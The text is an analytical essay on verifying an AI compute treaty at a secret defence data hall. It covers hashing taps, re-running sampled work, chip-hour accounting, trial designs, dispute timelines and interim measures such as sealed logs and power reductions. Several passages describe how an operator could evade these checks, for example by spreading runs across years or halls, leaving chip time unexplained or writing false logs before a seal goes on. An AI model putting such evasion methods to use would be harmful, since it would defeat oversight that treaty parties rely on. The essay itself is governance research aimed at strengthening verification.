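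*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would fingerprint all traffic entering or leaving a group of chips. It would copy the signal with passive optical splitters, then hash the copy and record the time. If inspectors later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounted for the traffic. The device exists only as a design, but the paper estimates that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

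If a developer secretly trained a commercial model in the defence hall and then copied it to the other side of the building, the file would have to pass through such a device at the hall's boundary, and the operator would have to explain it. The device would do less about a model that stayed in the hall. For that, inspectors would need taps inside the network. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* considers it possible to add them to existing data centres. The ministry would probably object more strongly to the taps, because they would reveal much more.

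A hash proves only that data has not changed. To find out whether the operator described its work truthfully, someone has to repeat some of it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, describes how rivals might do this. Taps record the work, the rival receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the data. Later the rival picks some hashes at random. The operator puts the matching data into a sealed set of computers at the same site, which repeat the calculation and report whether the results agree. Since neither government would trust the other's chips, several processors from different makers do the security-critical steps and check each other.

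Inspectors can check only a small share of the records. Suppose a forbidden run leaves 10,000 records that the operator has passed off as something else, and the inspectors re-run one record in every thousand. If every false record fails the test, the chance of missing all of them is about one in 22,000. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth. For the defence hall's chips, those limits are $90 million and $9 million.

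In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose repeating the work elsewhere, in a neutral data centre that both sides have checked. This could suit commercial models. A defence ministry is much less likely to send its secrets to a building that its rival helped to inspect, so Cankaya's approach of keeping all confidential data on site seems more realistic for the hall. Harack and colleagues also advise keeping AI equipment away from other sensitive sites where possible. The home country could do this by moving its 30,000 chips to a building with no other secrets.

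Results can disagree even when nobody has cheated, because a stray particle from space can flip a bit in a computer's memory and the checking software can have bugs. Cankaya warns that the agreement would soon collapse if the rival treated every error as a violation, but that if nobody investigated, a cheat could dismiss real evidence as a malfunction. The two governments would have to agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing a little more. They might repeat the job, then examine a larger sample, then let a neutral expert look at the original data inside the hall.

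### How much could stay secret

Inspectors might not have to check everything. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of bookkeeping in which an operator records how it used its chips and shows that the remaining time is too short for a forbidden run. Under the earlier assumptions, reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 69 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), and the defence hall has 263 million in a year. In its first year under the treaty, the home country could therefore leave up to about a quarter of the hall's time unexplained and still show that it had not completed a forbidden run there.

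Being allowed to leave some chip time unexplained would be valuable to a ministry with a few very secret projects, but the allowance shrinks quickly. If the operator could use 60% of the chips' capacity instead of 40%, a forbidden run would take only 46 million chip-hours, and the unexplained share would have to stay below 18%. An operator could also spread a run over several years, or save a half-trained model and continue training it in another hall. If the country had 40 halls of this size, the unexplained share of their combined time would have to stay below 1%. The limit could be higher if taps caught model files moving between halls.

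Most assessments from 2024 and 2025 concluded that the technical checks were not yet ready for use between rival governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. The three technical ones are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. The human methods could start sooner, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. In a defence hall, they would probably be few and carefully chosen.

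Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computing, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. The experts consulted by the UN's advisers disagreed widely. For checks built into the hardware, the most optimistic estimated two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it could never be done.

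### The same chips for permitted and forbidden work

The main objection to all of this is that permitted and forbidden AI work use the same machines. The experiments with power sensors answer part of this objection, since the sensors could usually distinguish training from running a model. But that difference may become harder to detect. In reinforcement learning, now a common way to improve models, a model produces many attempted answers and the operator updates it using the ones that scored well. Most of this work is running the model, so a chip doing it could look much like one running a model for military analysts.

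Inspectors need to know whether the chips in a protected hall were training a model. If negotiators instead limited all computation there, the defence hall would break the rule three times a year just by answering questions, because that work alone would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations every 96 days. Re-running samples of the work is the most promising way to check for training, because the sealed computers could report whether a job had changed the model without revealing what the model was or what anyone had asked it.

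Rules about the purpose of AI are much harder to check. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is an approved model secretly doing a forbidden task, such as helping with a fraud or a covert influence campaign. Detecting it requires examining the questions people ask the model. At a commercial site, a sealed computer might do this and report only violations. In a defence hall, the questions themselves are secret, and the ministry would have to trust the computer with all of them. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of work, governments would have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons.

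The objection is therefore much stronger against rules on use than against rules on the size of training runs. Negotiators would have a better chance of securing access to defence halls if inspectors checked only whether a large undeclared run had taken place there.

### A trial that could settle the question

Engineers are starting to test whole systems rather than parts. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes its pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the startup Lucid Computing, describes another, with 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. Lucid builds the system, and the institute tries to break it using a plan that Lucid does not see in advance. The two have agreed to publish the results even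 if the system fails.

This separation between builder and attacker is the best feature of the Lucid trial, which is meant to take 18 months. Lucid admits that its system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also reports that Amodo's review of the field found that several parts were behind schedule, including the security of the computers that re-run the work, and that nobody had started trying to break the re-running method.

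To convince two governments, a trial would need several thousand chips in a working defence data hall, or a good imitation of one. It would have to test whether inspectors detect hidden training and whether they learn anything else.

In the first test, the hosts would run training on some days and ordinary work on the rest, without telling the inspectors, who would have to say which days were which. If the inspectors detected hidden training on all of 29 training days, they could be 95% confident that their methods detect it at least 90% of the time. If they also raised no false alarms on 299 days of ordinary work, they could be equally confident that the false alarm rate was below 1% a day. One hall could finish both parts in about 11 months. Training is harder to detect in a single day than in a real run of 96 days, which would give inspectors many more chances.

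To test secrecy, the hosts could choose one of ten models each week and run it in the hall. A separate team would receive everything the inspectors had taken away and try to identify the model. If the team was right clearly more often than one time in ten, the inspections would be leaking information about the models. Choosing that team would be difficult, because the rival's intelligence agency would probably be the best at finding leaks but would have good reason not to report them. The host country would have to rely mainly on its own specialists, and might reasonably demand a wide margin of safety.

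Two rivals could run such a trial before they agreed on a treaty. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could let China and the United States cooperate on a wider range of AI risks. In the trial, each country could offer the other a hall running dummy workloads, so that a failed information barrier would reveal nothing valuable. They would have to repeat at least part of the trial when they bought new chips, because the power measurements by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp each come from a single H200.

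## Whether a decision can come in time

Even an inspection method that protected every secret would achieve little if governments were still arguing about access when the training run ended. A run can finish in days or weeks, and some of the evidence can disappear sooner. The procedures for settling such disputes take from half a day to several years.

### From twelve hours to almost five years

Each period in the table starts with the request or complaint, except in the last row, where it starts when the expert took up the case.

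| Procedure | Time | What has happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, council vote | 12 hours | The council has lost its chance to stop the inspection |
| Test-ban treaty, request for an explanation | 48 hours | The suspected state has answered |
| Test-ban treaty, council vote | 4 days | The council has approved or refused an inspection |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, access | About 6 days | Inspectors are inside the perimeter |
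| MIRI's draft AI treaty, access | 24 hours after the council approves, with no deadline for the council | Inspectors are at the site |
| Iran deal, access | 24 days | Iran must have done what the commission decided |
| Iran deal, return of UN sanctions | 65 days | The old sanctions apply again unless the Security Council votes otherwise |
| IAEA arbitration | Up to 60 days or more to appoint the tribunal, with no deadline for its ruling | The tribunal can start work |
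| WTO panel, Ukraine against Russia | About 2½ years | The panel has issued its report |
| Neutral expert, Indus dams | About 4¾ years | The expert is due to decide |

The comparison probably makes councils look faster than they would be, because nobody has used the chemical or test-ban procedures, while the two longest times come from real disputes. When the IAEA's board dealt with North Korea in 1993, it took 16 days to demand access and another 35 to report the refusal to the Security Council. The chemical convention also allows for the possibility that inspectors will be unavailable. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, before filing a request, a government may ask the Director-General whether the secretariat can act on it immediately.

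An AI treaty could shorten the deadline for an explanation more easily than any other deadline. The chemical convention allows ten days and MIRI's draft allows five. The test-ban treaty, in the text published by the organisation preparing to run it (CTBTO, 2023), gives a state 48 hours to answer another state's question. Sending the question and answer through the council can add two days. Forty-eight hours is enough for the home country to say in general terms what the defence hall does, though its security service might want longer to approve the wording.

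### Seven hours or twenty-nine days

The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the useful speed of all the chips together. If the hypothetical data centre puts all 100,000 chips to work, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and 40% used, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 25,000 seconds,

or about 7 hours. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> takes a hundred times as long, about 29 days.

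The rate assumed above is slow by current standards. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 7.3 days for 10<sup>22</sup> operations, if they used fast, low-precision arithmetic and half their capacity. That is about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second for each chip, two and a half times the assumed rate. Nvidia has since brought out faster chips, so the last column of the next table is for a hypothetical chip that does four times as much useful work as the H100.

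| | Original assumptions | H100, low precision | Four times the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations, whole data centre | 7 hours | 2.8 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations, defence hall | 23 hours | 9 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whole data centre | 29 days | 12 days | 2.9 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations, defence hall | 96 days | 39 days | 10 days |

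All these figures hold only if every chip works on one run without breaking down, so real runs would take somewhat longer. They also leave out the weeks or months engineers spend preparing a run, when an informant might notice something.

No procedure in the first table could interrupt a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit in MIRI's draft. At 10<sup>26</sup>, whether inspectors could arrive in time depends on the chips and on how soon the rival becomes suspicious. With the original chips in the defence hall, the rival could complain as late as day 90 under the chemical convention's timetable, or day 72 under the Iran deal's, and still get inspectors inside in time. With the fastest chips, it would have to complain within the first three and a half days under the chemical convention's timetable, and the Iran deal's would always be too slow.

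The treaty's limit therefore affects which institutions can enforce it. A low limit catches more dangerous models, particularly as algorithms improve, but leaves no time for a council to meet. Raising the limit allows more time but also permits more powerful models. If negotiators choose the limit before the dispute procedure, they could easily end up with a procedure that is too slow to enforce it.

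An inspection may still be useful after the training run has finished. Test-ban inspectors could not interrupt a nuclear explosion, so they would look for the traces it left. Under the CTBTO text, they have 60 days on site, which the council can extend by up to 70. A government that expects them to find traces may decide not to test. Inspections could deter AI violations in the same way, but only if the traces last long enough to be found. Unlike a nuclear tester, a violator caught late would still have a finished model that it could copy and use.

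### What will still be there

Buildings, cooling equipment and chips last for years. So do many power records, especially if an electricity company holds copies that the operator can't alter. Engineers' memories last too, but inspectors can use them only if the engineers are willing to talk. Scher and colleagues' draft would help preserve the physical evidence by requiring 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips and outside supervision when anyone destroys them.

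Inspectors can use this evidence to establish how much computing a hall could have done and roughly how much electricity it used, but they can learn much less from it about what the chips computed. For that, they need software, stored models and the operator's logs, which can all change or disappear quickly. Operators also delete such files for ordinary reasons, such as saving space or protecting customers, so missing files are poor evidence of cheating. A treaty could address this by requiring operators to keep certain records for, say, two years. A missing record would then be a breach, without anyone having to prove why it was missing.

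The two questions in the dispute over the hall therefore have very different deadlines. A tribunal can decide a year later whether the hall qualified for protection, because the defence contract and the building will still exist. By then it may be impossible to establish whether the developer trained a forbidden model there, unless someone secured the records in the first few hours.

### Holding matters still

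Interim measures are meant to secure those records, or to slow or stop the work, before anyone has decided who is right, so they have to be tolerable for a state that has done nothing wrong. The last column below lists suggestions for who could order each one, based on the principle that the more a measure burdens an innocent state, the more agreement it should need.

| Measure | What it achieves | Cost to a state wrongly accused | Who could order it |
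|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring exits | Keeps track of chips and equipment that leave | Delays at the gate and some exposure of routines | Nobody, if it starts automatically with a request |
| Preserving logs under seal | Keeps records of past work | Storage, and a small risk that someone breaks the seal | The technical secretariat, or nobody if automatic |
| Reducing power | Slows a run | All the hall's work slows down | The council, by a simple majority |
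| Suspending a workload | Stops a run | The defence ministry loses whatever the chips were doing | The council, by a larger majority, with quick review by a tribunal |

Exit monitoring is the only one of these measures that the chemical convention already provides. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site shows that the inspected state may record departing vehicles with its own traffic logs or photographs until the inspectors reach the site. Inspectors can later look inside departing vehicles other than private cars, though the state may shield secret cargo. In the timetable set out earlier, recording starts 48 hours after the request, and the defence hall could have done 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by then. At a data centre, the monitoring would also have to cover network connections, because a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can send a one-terabyte file in 80 seconds. It could perhaps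 record only how much data goes out.

Of the four measures, sealing the logs gives the most benefit for the burden it imposes. The operator copies its records onto storage that stays in the hall, both governments put seals on it, and nobody reads the copy until someone with authority allows it. The original records are already in the same building, which weakens any objection from the home country that the sealed copy would attract spies. A more serious weakness is that a seal protects records only from the moment it goes on. If the operator had been writing false logs for a month, the seal would preserve them, and inspectors would have to compare them with power data or repeat some of the computing work.

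Reducing a facility's power gives inspectors more time to arrive before a run ends. Suppose the rival becomes suspicious on day 80 of a 96-day run and inspectors need 24 days to get in. About 16 days of work remain, so the run would finish before they arrived. If the operator had to switch off half the racks, the remaining work would take about 33 days and the inspectors would arrive in time. However, an innocent ministry would lose half its computing for those 24 days, which is a considerable loss to impose because of a rival's suspicion.

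Suspension costs more because the chips sit idle. At the 2025 price of H100s, the hall's chips are worth about $940 million. If they last four years, each idle day wastes roughly $640,000. A six-day suspension would cost about $4 million, and one that lasted as long as Ukraine's trade case would cost nearly $600 million. The military risk may matter more than the money. If military analysts rely on the hall, a rival could lodge a complaint just before a confrontation to switch off their computers. A treaty could reduce this danger by suspending only work that might be training and letting finished models keep running, but that would require a way to tell the two kinds of work apart at a secret site. Operators should also save a sealed copy of the chips' current work before they stop it, because cutting the power first could erase the evidence that the order was meant to protect.

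### Who may act before the ruling

Under Article 18 of the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, and paragraph 18 of the document on which these agreements are based, a state cannot use arbitration to postpone an urgent demand from the IAEA's board. This rule is sensible to copy, because without it the home country could go to arbitration over its designation and spend 60 days or more appointing arbitrators while the chips kept running.

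The board can call only for action that helps verify that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. A demand for access or records fits that wording easily, but an order to shut down a plant fits it less well. The board can also only "call upon" the state to act, and North Korea refused when it was called upon. For an AI treaty's council to be able to suspend a workload, the treaty would have to grant that power explicitly.

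Scher and colleagues' draft lets technical staff who see worrying capabilities in a training run they are monitoring pause it until they consider it safe to continue. That works for runs the operator has declared. Under the draft, a state that discovers a run above the limit on its own territory must report and halt it, but this is little help when the state is behind the run. The rule that chips must be off whenever nobody can check them adequately is more useful here, because it applies without proof of a violation.

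Compensation would make all these orders easier to accept, though no fund could make up for a government's loss of an intelligence system during a crisis. Article 15 of the standard nuclear text is a modest precedent. Under it, the agency reimburses a state for extraordinary expenses caused by a specific agency request, if the agency agreed to do so beforehand. An AI treaty could pay for idle chips at a fixed daily rate if inspectors then found nothing. At $640,000 a day, a six-day suspension would cost $3.84 million, which a fund supported by the major powers could afford.

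Negotiators also have to decide what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Usually the inspected state benefits, because inspectors stay out. The Iran deal reversed this for sanctions. Under the text published by the UN Security Council (2016), a government that was still dissatisfied after 35 days in the deal's dispute process, and considered the breach significant, could notify the council. The council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it adopted none, the sanctions came back, so a veto, which normally protects an accused state, would have restored them.

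For the defence hall, the equivalent would be a rule that half the racks must be switched off after 30 days unless the council votes to leave them on. The home country would then have a reason to hurry. But the rule would give a single determined accuser a great deal of power. It might also drive the accused government out of the treaty, as Iran announced in advance that it would treat returning sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its deal. The automatic penalty should therefore probably be small enough that a government would rather accept it than leave.

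### Watching all the time

If the limit is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, training is so short that only continuous monitoring is fast enough, since any procedure that begins with a complaint begins too late. At 10<sup>26</sup>, the hall's original chips leave the rival about three months, so other procedures could also be fast enough. With chips ten times as fast, almost nothing but continuous monitoring would be.

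Continuous monitoring has precedents. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals around the world. They also note that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. But neither example is closely comparable to a foreign monitor in a defence ministry's computer hall, because the regulator's inspectors work for the plant's own government and the IAEA's cameras mostly watch declared civilian sites.

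The difficulty is worse in the near term. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. That is encouraging for commercial data centres, but it means the quickest way to start monitoring a classified one is to put foreign inspectors in the building. Scher and colleagues accept this, and expect that chips will need to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off until secure remote methods exist.

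Continuous monitoring also reveals patterns that a single visit would not. If the hall's activity doubled every time the navy went to sea, a rival with a year of readings would notice and could treat the next increase as a warning. The home country could prevent this by releasing the readings 30 days late. If a prohibited run lasted 96 days, the rival would still have 66 days to react, but it would learn of a 10-day run nearly three weeks after the run ended.

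A better design would separate recording from reading. Sensors that send out only an alarm could also record continuously, with the data sealed on site. The rival could ask for the sealed record only after an alarm or a formal complaint. This would expose much less than a live feed and would preserve the evidence from the start of a run, before anyone suspects anything. The home country will say that some alarms are false, so a council or panel would still have to rule on whether to open the record. That ruling could take weeks without much harm to the evidence, but a run in progress would continue unless the alarm also triggered a pause.

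Monitoring can also stop altogether, as the IAEA (2025) said its inspection work in Iran did after the June 2025 attacks. An AI treaty would need to set how long the defence hall's instruments could stop reporting before the chips had to stop. A week without data would be long enough to complete about 7% of a forbidden run on the original chips, or nearly three quarters of one on chips ten times as fast.
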